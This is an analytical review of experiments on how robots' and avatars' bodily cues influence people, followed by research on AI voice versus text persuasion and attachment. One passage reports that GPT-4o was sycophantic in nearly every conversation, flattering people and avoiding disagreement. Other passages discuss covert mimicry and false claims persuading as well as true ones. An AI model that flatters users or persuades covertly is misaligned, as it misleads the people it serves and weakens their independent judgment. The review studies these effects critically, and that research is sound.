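Avatars and robots can influence people with their bodies as well as their voices. In experiments, bodily signals have changed how harshly people judged a character in a story, how much tedious work they did for a robot and how quickly they obeyed a request to evacuate. But most of the experiments are small, and some signals had no effect or made the robot less persuasive. In nearly all the experiments, researchers scripted the robot's behaviour or controlled it remotely, so the results are weaker evidence about robots that choose their own movements.

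Urakami and Seaborn (2022), in *Nonverbal cues in human-robot interaction*, define a nonverbal cue as anything in the exchange besides words that a person finds meaning in, whether or not anyone meant the robot to send it. A motor's whine or a robot's stillness can be a cue. They also point out that most research varies one cue at a time, and that much less examines whether the cues change people's attitudes or behaviour.

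### Body against voice

In the experiment reported in *Designing persuasive robots* (Chidambaram, Chiang and Mutlu, 2012), 32 people received suggestions from a robot that used vocal cues, bodily cues, both or neither. People followed the suggestions more often when the robot used nonverbal cues than when it used none, and bodily cues were more effective than vocal ones.

As in Mehrabian's experiments, the result depends on how much each channel varied, and synthetic voices were much less expressive in 2012 than they are now. The comparison therefore doesn't show that bodies generally persuade more than voices. It also doesn't show which bodily cues mattered, because the robot used them together.

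### Gaze and gesture

Ham, Cuijpers and Cabibihan (2015), in *Combining Robotic Persuasive Strategies*, tested gaze and gesture separately. Nao, a small humanoid robot, told the fable of the boy who cried wolf to 64 people in Singapore, two at a time. It looked at each listener in turn for half of the pairs and stared at a point between the two listeners for the rest. Nao's eyes can't move, so "gaze" here means the direction of its head. Half of each group also saw it gesture, for example by holding its hands to its mouth when the boy shouted. The researchers copied the movements from a video of a professional actor, and the words were the same every time.

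Afterwards, listeners rated the boy on nine scales, such as bad to good, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a score from −3 to 3. Because the moral of the story is that lying is wrong, a lower score meant that the robot had been more persuasive.

| | Robot stared between the listeners | Robot looked at the listeners |
|---|---|---|
| No gestures | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Gestures | 0.95 | 0.07 |

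Ham and colleagues conclude that gaze made the robot more persuasive, since the average score was 0.26 with gaze and 0.61 without it (lower scores mean more persuasion). But the whole difference comes from the listeners who saw gestures. Among those who saw none, the robot was slightly less persuasive when it looked at them, though that difference could easily be due to chance. The robot was by far the least persuasive when it gestured without looking at anyone, with a score of 0.95.

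A robot that gestures while looking at the gap between two people may seem to be addressing nobody. This fits Urakami and Seaborn's more general point that cues strengthen a message when they agree and weaken it when they conflict. Even when the robot looks at people, the results don't clearly show that gestures help, because the drop from 0.45 to 0.07 was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.10).

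Sixteen of the 64 listeners misjudged whether the robot had looked at them. The main analysis leaves them out, although including them gave the same pattern. More seriously, the two people in each session always saw the same version and may have affected each other's reactions, but the analysis treats their responses as independent. Even the most persuasive version left listeners about neutral towards the boy, and nobody had asked them beforehand what they thought of lying.

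The four versions of the robot differed in persuasiveness but got similar ratings for qualities such as likeability and intelligence. A company that tracked only customer ratings could therefore miss a change in how much its robot influences people.

Gaze may work by holding attention. Ham and colleagues cite an experiment by Mutlu and others in which people remembered a robot's story better when the robot looked at them more. A later experiment by van Dijk and others found that gestures helped memory but gaze did not. Van Dijk's robot looked away in an arbitrary direction, whereas Mutlu's may have looked at somebody else. People who see a robot talking to someone else may stop listening, so Mutlu's result could come from the harm of being ignored as much as from the benefit of being looked at.

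Gaze can also make people feel watched. According to Mishra and colleagues (2023), Schellen and colleagues found that people who deceived a robot were more honest in later rounds if it had looked at them during the deception. An insurer might want its claims avatar to have this effect, and many of its honest customers would benefit. But an honest customer might find the stare intimidating and claim less than she was entitled to. Schellen and colleagues did not test for this.

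### Facial expression

People can read a robot's expression as an answer to a question. In *Emotionally Expressive Robots*, Zibetti, Palmer and colleagues (2025) had 22 children aged about 6 to 11 make a necklace with QTRobot, a 63-centimetre robot with a face on a screen. A child chose a bead and showed it to the robot, which reacted happily or sadly without words, using its face, its body or both. The child could then keep the bead or pick another. An experimenter operated the robot remotely.

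| How the robot reacted | Child kept the bead after a happy reaction | Child replaced the bead after a sad reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Body only | 39 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Face only | 40 of 44 | 41 of 44 |
| Face and body | 38 of 44 | 41 of 44 |

The children went along with the robot in 241 of 264 turns, or 91 percent. The beads they kept after a happy reaction are weak evidence of influence, because the robot reacted in every turn and there is no record of how often children would have kept their first choice without a reaction. The sad reactions are stronger evidence, because children then gave up 94 percent of the beads they had just chosen, and few would do that without some reason.

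Zibetti and colleagues expected the face and body together to have more influence than either alone, but found no difference. The children already complied about 90 percent of the time with one signal, so a second could add very little. The game also gave them no reason to resist. The robot was their partner and its reactions were the only clue to which beads it liked, so the children may just have been considerate. The experiment shows that children can understand a robot's expressions and will act on them, but not that a robot could persuade them to do something they didn't want to do.

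In *Improving Request Compliance Through Robot Affect* (Moshkina, 2012), a humanoid robot asked people to evacuate during a mock search-and-rescue exercise. They responded earlier and faster when it showed nervousness or fear through nonverbal signals. People have good reason to react this way to each other, since a frightened person has often noticed a danger. A robot programmed to show fear could save lives if the danger is real, but a shop could use the same display to hurry customers out at closing time.

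*A Matter of Height* (Faber, Grishko and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Wills and colleagues that people were more willing to donate when a robot's gaze and facial expressions followed human social norms than when the robot did not respond to its surroundings.

Zibetti and colleagues cite an experiment by Becker and others in which people played a game that involved entrusting coins to a robot. They trusted an emotional robot less than a neutral one and cooperated with it less. A smile can mean friendliness in a shared task but pleasure at the other player's loss in a competitive one, so the same expression may have opposite effects in a classroom and a negotiation.

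### Distance

Researchers often treat distance as a response, changing something else about a robot or avatar and measuring how far away people stay. One influential explanation of how people respond is *equilibrium theory*, which Argyle and Dean proposed in 1965. According to the theory, eye contact and closeness both make an encounter more intimate, so people who get too much of one reduce the other. Strangers in a crowded lift, for example, look at the floor.

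*Equilibrium revisited* describes a test of this theory in virtual reality. Participants walked towards and around a virtual person, supposedly for a memory task, while the system tracked their position. Women kept further away when the figure looked at them, but men did not.

In *Human-robot proxemics*, Mumm and Mutlu (2011) made Wakamaru, a humanlike robot, either likeable or dislikeable and had it either look at people or avert its gaze. People who disliked the robot stayed further away when it looked at them, as equilibrium theory predicts. Gaze did not affect the distance kept by people who liked it. People who disliked the robot also told it less about themselves.

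The theory therefore seems to hold only for some people or some robots. Perhaps a liked robot's gaze does not feel too intimate, so people have nothing to compensate for. The owner of a robot that collects personal information also has a motive to make it likeable, since people may then confide in it more without backing away.

There is much less evidence on whether a robot can persuade people by standing closer. *Social robot persuasiveness based on gaze and proximity* describes an experiment in which people watched videos of a Nao robot in a shop, either near or far and with or without eye contact. They were less keen on the robot when it was close and looked at them, as equilibrium theory would suggest. But viewers can't feel crowded by a robot on a screen the way shoppers can, or step away from it, so the experiment is better evidence of what people think of a pushy robot than of what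 they do when they meet one.

People's reactions also change as they get used to a robot. *A long-term Human-Robot Proxemic study* (Walters, Oskoei and colleagues, 2011) used a robot that measured and controlled its own distance from people. How close people let it come changed mostly in the first two sessions, then stayed fairly steady for the remaining four weeks. Some people briefly wanted more distance, possibly because the robot had malfunctioned. A single-session experiment may therefore mostly capture how people react to something new.

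A robot that controls how close it comes has to measure the distance anyway, so its developer could store the measurements with the transcript.

### Height

Taller people tend to seem more competent and persuasive, and others comply with them more. Faber and colleagues tested whether this also applies to a robot that looks nothing like a person. Their robot was a square table on wheels, built from stackable modules so they could change its height from 95 to 132 centimetres without changing its colour, shape or materials.

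Forty-four students did a short computer task and were told that the experiment was over. While each student sat in an armchair waiting for course credit, a researcher used a PlayStation controller to steer a table into the room and stop it 110 centimetres away. The table did not speak, but it carried a tablet that invited the student to answer a 300-question questionnaire, with a chance to stop after every 25 questions.

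Students answered an average of 132.9 questions for the short table and 80.6 for the tall one. With the short table, 17 of 22 students picked up the tablet, compared with 15 of 22 with the tall one. The table's height seems to have affected how long students continued more than whether they started.

Students who met the tall table also reported more discomfort than those who met the short one (2.74 compared with 1.87 on a nine-point scale). Faber and colleagues suggest that people comply with a robotic object because it seems pleasant or cute, but with tall people because they seem to have authority. A simpler possibility is that students wanted the tall table to leave. It waited nearby while they answered and left when they returned the tablet, so anyone it made uncomfortable had a reason to finish early.

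The statistical evidence is marginal. Faber and colleagues report *p* = 0.05 for both the number of questions and the discomfort, but their test statistics correspond to values just above 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. The analysis also adjusted for the students' own age and height. A larger experiment could easily find a smaller difference or none.

Other findings on height conflict, perhaps because height means different things in different robots. Faber and colleagues cite work by Rae and others on telepresence robots, which show a distant human operator on a screen. The operator had less authority when the robot was shorter than the participant. This resembles the usual effect of human height, which makes sense because participants were talking to a person. But Hiroi and Ito found that people preferred to talk to a robot that did not reach their eye level. The 132-centimetre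 table probably reached the eye level of a student in an armchair, so its height relative to the student may have mattered more than its absolute height.

None of the students said that the table's features had affected their decision. They said they liked to help, were curious, or had an exam to revise for. These reasons may all have been true, but a student can't know how many questions she would have answered for a shorter table. Interviews are therefore a poor way to detect this kind of influence. Records of the request are too, because the tablet showed the same text for both tables.

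### Touch

Physical contact with a robot can get people to work harder. In an experiment by Shiomi and colleagues (2016), a robot asked people to do a simple, monotonous task. People made more effort if the robot had touched them, or if they had touched the robot, than if there had been no touch.

The same laboratory built a huge teddy-bear-like robot that hugs people back. *A Hug from a Robot Encourages Prosocial Behavior* (Shiomi et al., 2017) found that its hugs made people more generous. *A Robot that Encourages Self-Disclosure by Hug* (Shiomi, Nakata et al., 2017) found that being hugged also encouraged people to talk about themselves.

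The proposed reason comes from research on human touch. Hugs between people can lower blood pressure, protect against stress, and release oxytocin, a hormone that supports bonding and trust. A robot's hug might have some of the same effects. But people may also feel they owe something to anyone who has been kind to them, or may be in a good mood after hugging a giant teddy bear. The experiments on giving and self-disclosure don't separate these explanations.

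Whether a robot's hug is manipulative depends more on its purpose than on how it influences the person. A lonely man might be glad that a hug helped him talk about his wife's death. He might feel differently if the robot belonged to a company that used what he said to sell him things.

Even a small gesture may influence people. PsyPost's *A pat on the hand from a humanoid robot boosts positive feelings* (2021) reports an experiment in which a small plastic robot counselled students and patted some of them on the hand. Those students felt better during the conversation and complied more with the robot. They mostly described the touch as warm, pleasant and appropriate.

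The researchers could not tell how much of the good feeling came from the robot's friendly appearance, and they suspect that a more mechanical robot might not get the same results. Appearance alone can't explain why the students who received a pat differed from those who did not, but people might welcome a pat only from a robot that looks friendly. Shiomi and colleagues note that a few earlier studies found negative reactions to robots that touched people, even when people were happy to touch the robot.

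### Avatars that copy their listeners

People often unintentionally imitate each other's posture and movements, and they tend to think better of someone who imitates them. Psychologists call this the *chameleon effect*. Bailenson and Yee (2005), in *Digital Chameleons*, tested whether software could use it. Participants wore virtual-reality headsets and listened to a computer-controlled character present an argument. The character repeated some listeners' own head movements four seconds later, and played back a different participant's movements to the rest.

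The comparison is well designed because the character moved its head in a natural, human way in both versions, which differed only in whether it copied the listener's movements. Listeners found the copying character more persuasive and rated its personality more favourably, even though they generally did not notice the copying.

The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, quotes Bailenson and Yee's warning that software that copies people's movements "may become commonplace" in virtual reality, chat rooms and video games, and can be as subtle or as obvious as its designers want. A human salesman would struggle to listen while copying every customer's nods. A headset already tracks head movements to draw the scene, so the software only needs to store them for four seconds before repeating them.

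Later experiments give less cause for concern. In 2016, the psychologists Joanna Hale and Antonia Hamilton reported two experiments with virtual characters that copied people's head and upper-body movements. In the first, people felt more rapport with the characters that copied them. In the second, a preregistered attempt to repeat this result with 40 participants, copying had no effect on rapport or trust.

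These experiments measured rapport and trust, while Bailenson and Yee also measured agreement with an argument, so the results do not directly contradict each other. But mimicry is supposed to persuade people by making them like the character. If mimicry doesn't reliably make people like or trust a character, its effect on persuasion is also in doubt. That effect may depend on details such as the delay or how much the listener moves, or the first result may have been an overestimate.

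If mimicry does work, it would be unusually hard to detect. A reviewer with a transcript would see only the argument, and one with a video of the avatar would see ordinary nods and tilts. To find the copying, she would also need a record of the user's movements and would have to compare the two with the right delay. She could still miss it if a designer varied the delay or copied only some movements. Blending a voter's face into a politician's photograph, as Bailenson and others did in their election experiments, is also hard to detect, because the picture looks unremarkable to everyone who doesn't know the voter.

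### Null results and resistance

Making a robot look more human does not reliably make people obey it. McClurg (2025), in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, lists four earlier publications on compliance in which researchers varied how human-like a robot was and found no significant effect. These publications aren't fully independent, since two come from largely the same team. An experiment can also miss a real effect if it has too few participants.

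By contrast, a study by Agrawal and Williams in the same review found that people obeyed a robot security guard more often when they perceived it as more human-like. This doesn't establish that designing a robot to look human makes people obey it, because people who take robots seriously might both see them as more human and obey them more. The experiments that varied the design avoid this problem, and they found no effect.

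Social cues can also provoke *reactance*, the irritation people feel when they think someone is trying to limit their freedom to choose, which often leads them to resist. In an experiment Ghazali and colleagues reported in 2018, people got advice from an artificial agent without a robot body, a robot with a human-like face that spoke and blinked, or a robot that also moved its head, changed its expression and varied its tone of voice. The most expressive robot provoked the most reactance, especially among people who felt involved in the task.

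This counts against the theory that Ham and colleagues started from, that each additional social cue makes a machine more persuasive. An expressive robot may seem more like someone with an agenda, and people who care about a decision may resent the pressure. Similarly, an exaggerated urgent voice lowered people's intention to buy in Zhang and colleagues' shopping experiment.

However, more expressive robots do not always provoke more reactance. A year earlier, Ghazali and colleagues had found that social cues reduced people's resistance to a robot that used bossy language. A friendly face may soften a rude order but add unwelcome pressure to ordinary advice. To establish this, researchers would need to vary both the wording and the expressions on several tasks. For now, it is hard to predict whether a livelier face would help a given robot.

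The true effects of gaze, height or a pat on the hand are also probably smaller than the experiments with positive results suggest. Small studies are easier to publish when they find an effect, and with a few dozen participants, only a large difference is likely to reach statistical significance.

### Robots that choose their own gestures

Researchers who script a robot can keep its words the same while they change its movements. A robot run by a language model writes its own sentences and can choose its own gestures, so both vary from one conversation to the next. In *Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots*, Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues (2025) piloted an experiment with such a robot by connecting Pepper, a humanoid with movable arms and hands, to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The model interpreted what people said, wrote the replies and chose gestures such as "bow",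 "explain" and "wink".

Twelve people each divided 100 Swiss francs among three fictional charities, 20 school lessons among five subjects, and 400 grams of food among five kinds of ingredient. After each division, the robot argued for whichever option the person had given the least, and the person could then change the division. People complied in 22 of the 36 attempts, or 61 percent. They complied in 9 of 12 attempts about food, 7 of 12 about school subjects and 6 of 12 about charities.

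These figures don't measure what the gestures contributed, because every participant talked to a robot that gestured. The researchers instead varied whether Pepper wore a jacket and glasses, and in one version the model's instructions described it as a professional adviser dressed that way. Estimating the effect of the body would require a comparison with a motionless Pepper, or with the same model speaking through a loudspeaker.

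Even the 61 percent is hard to interpret as persuasion. Nobody did the tasks without advice, so some people might have changed their division anyway on second thoughts. The robot usually asked for very little, such as moving 10 of the 100 francs to the charity a person had favoured least. It also praised people's choices and gave reasons for its suggestions. The small request, the praise or the reasons could explain why people agreed, and a transcript would show all three.

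The results for clothing were mixed, and the pilot was too small to settle much. People complied in 9 of 12 attempts when Pepper was dressed and had the adviser's instructions, compared with 6 of 12 when it was undressed. But on average, people moved further in the direction it suggested when it was undressed (46 percent against 37 percent), possibly because of two unusual participants.

Participants' accounts suggest the gestures helped the robot seem human. One was sometimes unsure what a gesture meant but liked that the robot moved its head while speaking. Others found the movements limited or robotic. Technical problems probably affected these impressions too. The robot took about three seconds to reply, people couldn't interrupt it, and it misheard at least one word in 39 percent of what they said.

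One participant said the robot was not persuasive at all, yet complied with all three of its suggestions. Participants changed how they divided the imaginary money, but their general attitudes towards the topics showed no sign of change. Much of what the pilot measured may therefore have been compliance without persuasion. Someone asked politely to move 10 francs may find it easier to agree than to argue.

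*Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) proposes a theory of how an AI agent's knowledge shapes the way it persuades. The paper cites earlier findings that gaze, head movements, gestures and facial expressions make scripted robots more persuasive. But its own test used a text chatbot with 113 people, and it left the agent's persuasive behaviour out of the main model because researchers lack reliable ways to measure message content and delivery. The evidence that bodily signals can influence people therefore still comes mainly from robots whose movements a person chose.

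A language model could in principle learn which gestures work, much as a speech model can learn which tone raters prefer. It might make a robot lean forward when a customer hesitates, simply because customers who saw this were more likely to agree. During the pilot, Pepper's model picked from a fixed set of animations by following researchers' written instructions, and did not learn gestures in this way.

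A fixed set of gestures is also easier to record than tone of voice. When a model selects a gesture by name, the developer can log the name and time alongside the words, so a reviewer could see that the robot winked as it asked for a donation. The log would not show how the wink looked to the person, and a robot that generated its movements continuously would have no gesture names to log.

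## What spoken conversations with AI do to opinions and attachment

Spoken conversations with AI can change people's opinions, but there is little evidence that they do so more than written ones. Most researchers have measured the effect of the whole conversation, partly because words and voice affect each other in a live exchange and are hard to study separately.

The evidence on attachment is mixed too. In a four-week trial, people who talked to ChatGPT ended up slightly less dependent on it than people who typed, once the researchers adjusted for how long each person used it.

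### GPT-4o against human speakers

In 2024, OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o's voice could shift people's party preferences in a hypothetical choice. More than 3,800 people took part, all in US states where forecasters considered the Senate race safe. Some listened to a recorded clip and others had a conversation, and the speaker was either GPT-4o or a human. GPT-4o's clips were 78 percent as effective as the human clips, and its conversations were 65 percent as effective as the human ones.

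A week later, OpenAI measured an effect of 0.8 percent for the AI conversations and −0.72 percent for the AI clips, so almost no effect remained. The debriefing, in which participants heard clips supporting the other side, came after this second survey, so it can't explain the drop. These figures don't show whether the human speakers' effect lasted longer.

The experiment compared an AI with people, not speech with text. OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk as low for voice and just inside the medium range for text, but this may not mean that text is more persuasive, because the two tests differed in other ways. The text test measured opinions on political topics and used articles by professional writers as its standard, while the voice test measured party preferences and used human speakers. People probably change their minds about a single policy more easily than about a party.

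Comparisons of how long the effects last have the same problem. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect of written conversations with GPT-4o remained after a month. That is far more than OpenAI found for voice after a week, but the written conversations were about political issues and the participants were British.

Outside testers worried more specifically that false information might be more persuasive when GPT-4o spoke it, especially if it was instructed to sound emotive or emphatic. To test this, researchers would need to play people the same false claims in an emotive voice and a flat one, because a comparison with human speakers doesn't address it.

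### Ten minutes about feminism

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, studied opinion change in longer spoken conversations. They asked 616 people in Britain to rate feminism from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Of these, 452 then talked to GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The rest recorded a short statement of their own views, which helps separate the effect of the AI from the effect of thinking aloud.

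The researchers gave GPT-4o one of the two positions to maintain, or no position, and never told it to persuade anyone. The table shows how far each group's opinions moved compared with those of the people who only recorded their views. A negative number means a move towards "not far enough".

| Position given to GPT-4o | Change in opinion | Conversations rated sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Not far enough | −0.96 | 87.4% |
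| None | −0.37 | 98.2% |
| Too far | +0.38 | 86.9% |

Opinions moved towards whichever position GPT-4o had, and towards the view that feminism had not gone far enough when it had none. Frantzi and colleagues think the model leans towards that view by default and argues better for positions it leans towards. When it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, it introduced facts or examples in 98 percent of conversations and usually responded to the person's own reasons. When it argued that feminism had gone too far, it hedged and changed the subject more often, and it addressed the reasons of only 24.5 percent of the people who disagreed. But good arguments that feminism has gone too far may be scarcer, and some participants may have been reluctant to express that view.

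GPT-4o was sycophantic in nearly all the conversations, meaning that it praised people and softened or avoided disagreement so much that their views went largely unchallenged. Sycophancy had no detectable link with opinion change, but people enjoyed sycophantic conversations more, felt that the AI agreed with them more and found it more persuasive.

The lack of a link between sycophancy and opinion change is weak evidence that flattery doesn't persuade, because only about 40 conversations contained no sycophancy. The estimated difference was −0.05 points (standard error 0.25), with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.54 to 0.44, which includes an effect as large as that of the "too far" conversations. Flattery might also push people on both sides further the way they already lean, so that the changes cancel out. Frantzi and colleagues checked for this and found no clear sign of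 it, but they did not assign sycophancy at random.

Participants rated GPT-4o about equally persuasive whichever position it argued, although it moved opinions more than twice as far in one direction as in the other. User ratings would have failed to show this difference, as they did with Ham and colleagues' storytelling robots.

None of this shows what GPT-4o's voice contributed. The researchers used a cascaded voice system, although people could interrupt it. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the conversations from transcripts and agreed with a human coder 92.1 percent of the time, but neither judged tone. If the voice sounded less sure when it read a hedged sentence, any effect of that tone would be counted as an effect of the hedging. No participants had the same conversation in writing, so the experiment can't show whether people would have changed their minds as much by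 reading.

### Speech compared with text

The few experiments that include both speech and text are small or concern shopping. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 argued against whichever side of a question the participant leaned towards. The 24 people who talked to it aloud and the 32 who conversed with it in writing both changed their minds more than a control group who discussed an unrelated topic.

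The people who listened to GPT-5 also saw a transcript, so that is not a test of speech against text. The groups were also very small, with 24 people in one and 32 in the other. An experiment of that size has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about *d* = 0.76 or larger. The effects of a persuasive tone on attitudes in Van Zant and Berger's experiments were all much smaller.

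Marketing researchers have directly compared spoken and written assistants, with conflicting results. In *Is voice really persuasive?* (2022), 450 people used a shopping assistant that wrote, spoke, or spoke while showing the conversation as text. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the written assistant seemed the most human, and seeming human improved people's opinion of the brand and their intention to buy. Listening also took more mental effort than reading, which made people more aware that the assistant was trying to persuade them.

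In *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (Voorveld, Panteli and colleagues, 2024), a conversational agent recommended a camera to 212 participants. Some read the recommendation, while others heard it in a voice that adapted its prosody to what the user already knew. Such a voice might stress "waterproof" when it first mentions that feature, but not when the user has just asked about it. People who heard this voice liked the brand more than those who read the recommendation, apparently because the agent seemed more human and more personal.

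Voorveld and colleagues suggest that synthetic speech helps only above a certain quality, which could explain the conflicting results. If they are right, today's voices should do better than those in either experiment. But an attitude to a camera brand is easy to change, and neither result is much evidence about political opinions or medical decisions. No large trial appears to have compared spoken and written AI conversations on a political question. The phone-call experiment in *The Sound of Persuasion* was large enough, but it compared only male and female voices.

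Studies of human speakers give some idea of what such a trial might find. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work in which political messages were slightly more persuasive as video than as text, and an experiment in which good, nonjudgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. A small average advantage for speech would fit these results.

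### How much an AI can say aloud

There is also good reason to expect AI to persuade people less in speech than in writing. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute AI's persuasive advantage over humans to the amount of information it provides, and speech delivers information more slowly than text on a screen.

In four experiments with 6,923 people, AI models or human persuaders argued for a policy or asked for a donation in a text chat. The AI models changed opinions more than every group of humans did, including debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The AI wrote 294 words per reply and began in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds.

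The researchers then made the AI's replies about as short as the debaters' and had it wait about as long before sending them. Against debaters who had practised with the AI that beat them, its advantage fell from 4.1 percentage points to zero. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. People also thought its arguments were weaker and felt they had learned less, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much.

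Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in average persuasive effect. This figure applies to group averages and doesn't show how much the number of claims affects whether a particular person changes her mind. Accuracy seemed to matter little, since false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

The same 294-word reply would take 98 seconds to say at 180 words a minute. The unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words in an average conversation, while GPT-4o and the participant together said about 1,310 in Frantzi and colleagues' spoken conversations. A voice assistant would need much longer to recite 37 claims, and most users would interrupt it or hang up. If claims are what persuade people, speech removes much of the AI's advantage.

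This argument is sound, but it doesn't show that a voice adds nothing. All the persuaders in these experiments used text, so tone of voice couldn't explain any differences between them. Mehrabian's experiment had the opposite problem, because single words carry little information. The slowed AI also differed from the fast one in timing as well as in the amount of information. A 92-second wait is itself a signal, and people found the slower AI more human.

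The slower, restricted AI still did as well as the coached debaters, who moved opinions by 9.7 percentage points compared with a control conversation. An assistant that talked at an ordinary pace and argued that well would still have considerable influence, whether or not its voice added to it.

The amount of information may also matter less for what people do than for what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a study by some of the same researchers, compared the effects of AI conversations on attitudes and behaviour. In one experiment, conversations that people said taught them more also changed their attitudes more (*r* = 0.85), but did not change their behaviour more (*r* = −0.16). Models instructed to provide information changed attitudes more than models given other instructions, but did not change behaviour more.

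That leaves more room for delivery to affect behaviour, but doesn't show that it does. Some kinds of information clearly can affect behaviour. In Hackenburg and colleagues' last experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. An AI told to describe what donations achieve raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a control conversation, while professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. People rated the AI higher on every method of encouraging gifts that the researchers asked about, so it is hard to tell which methods worked.

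Voice could also matter by getting people to talk to AI more often or for longer. Most of the effect of a single conversation fades. In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, the AI's effect on attitudes fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 after five to ten months. They suggest that how often people encounter an AI may matter more than how persuasive each encounter is. If so, a voice chatbot that people enjoy talking to could influence them more over a year than a text chatbot that is more persuasive in each conversation.

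### Four weeks of text or voice

During early testing of GPT-4o, OpenAI noticed users saying things like "This is our last day together", which it took as a possible sign of attachment. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab later ran a four-week trial to study attachment more systematically. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 981 people, who were told to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day.

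The researchers randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. The table shows how long people used each version per day, and how the two voice groups differed from the text group at the end of the study after adjusting for that time. A negative difference means the voice group did better than the text group.

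| | Text | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of use per day | 4.35 | 5.56 | 6.16 |
| Loneliness, 1–4 | comparison group | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence, 1–5 | comparison group | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use | comparison group | −0.03 | −0.04 |

All six differences are statistically significant but very small. Dependence and problematic use were no higher with the engaging voice than with the neutral one, which counts against the common assumption that a more human-sounding chatbot must make people more attached.

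Adjusting for time makes the results harder to interpret, because the voice itself may affect how long people talk. Suppose an engaging voice leads a lonely man to talk to ChatGPT for half an hour a day instead of five minutes, and the extra time makes him dependent on it. The adjusted analysis compares him with people who typed for half an hour, who may be just as dependent, so the voice looks harmless. Fang and colleagues found that people who used ChatGPT for longer were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end of the study. But they did not assign the amount of use at random, so loneliness could also have led people to use it more.

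The small advantages of voice shrank as daily use increased. Among heavier users, the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than text was, even though a reserved voice might seem safer.

The two voices differed in their instructions as well as their sound. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, gives the instructions. The engaging version was to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and to reflect the user's emotions. The neutral version was to be "formal, composed, and efficient", to stay neutral whatever the user felt and to keep its answers concise.

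ChatGPT's engaging and neutral voices differed in wording as well as tone. Fang and colleagues used a language model to classify ChatGPT's messages, and it labeled 42.7 percent as empathetic with the engaging voice, 28.5 percent with the neutral voice and 47.4 percent in text. Heavy users of the neutral voice might have done worse because ChatGPT sounded cold or because what it said was less often empathetic. Researchers could separate these explanations by having both voices speak the same replies, at least in a shorter experiment.

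The researchers randomly assigned each person in the voice groups to hear either Ember, which sounds male, or Sol, which sounds female. In an exploratory analysis, people who heard a voice of the opposite gender were lonelier and more dependent at the end. Random assignment makes this better evidence than a comparison of people who chose their own voice. But this is one of many relationships the researchers examined, and Ember and Sol may differ in warmth or liveliness as well as gender.

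Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but a holiday or a change of season could have caused that. About 70 percent of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice feature before, so their first month with it may be a poor guide to how it affects someone who chooses to talk to it every evening for two years.

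### What people tell a voice

In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who typed to a chatbot revealed more about themselves than people who spoke to it. The researchers suggest that this is because typing is more private, particularly in public places. Someone on a bus can type that her marriage is in trouble, but she is unlikely to say it aloud.

The chatbot's own messages may also have contributed. In text conversations, ChatGPT's replies contained about as much personal disclosure as the user's messages, even though it has no private life to reveal, and people often respond to personal disclosure with their own. People shared more information and thoughts with the engaging voice than with the neutral one, but not more feelings. The livelier voice may have encouraged them to talk, but the different wording could also explain this.

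People say more when they speak. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) compared survey interviews conducted by an AI in voice and in text. Spoken answers were much longer, came faster and took less effort. *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (Jain and Wang, 2026) analysed 957 debates between students and an AI. Students who spoke used more words and repeated themselves more, but also covered a wider range of ideas.

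These findings are consistent with Fang and colleagues', because a long answer can be less revealing than a short one. A man might talk for two minutes about his new kitchen without mentioning that he paid for it with his late mother's money, but then type that in a single line. A company could still learn more about its customers from the spoken answer, which may include details he wouldn't have bothered to type.

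What people reveal also depends on whether they chose to speak. When participants in the interview study could choose, many preferred to type, and those who chose voice were especially positive about the conversation afterwards. A trial that assigns people to voice includes many who would rather have typed, so it may underestimate how much regular users of a voice assistant confide in it.

The topic also matters. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a trial with the same design as Fang and colleagues', including the three kinds of topic and the neutral and expressive voices. Emotional support accounted for 43.1 percent of conversations among people told to discuss personal topics, but only 9.6 percent among those who could choose freely. A product that starts a conversation each evening by asking about the user's day could produce more intimate conversations than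 one that merely has a warm voice, and that difference would be visible in a transcript.

There is less evidence on whether a human-like voice makes confiding feel safer. OpenAI worried in 2024 that such a voice could lead people to trust a model more than its accuracy justifies. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who trusted ChatGPT more were also more dependent on it, but the researchers measured trust at the end, so dependence may have led to trust. In the shopping experiment with 450 people, listening made participants more aware of persuasion, which suggests that a voice can even make people warier.

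Timing may also affect how comfortable people feel. Fang and colleagues' classifier flagged 3.2 percent of ChatGPT's written messages, and 14.2 percent of its messages in the engaging voice, for failing to recognise that a user was uncomfortable or needed space. The researchers suspect that the voice sometimes interrupted people. If interruptions are the cause, a system that waits for people to finish should make this mistake less often, even with the same language model.

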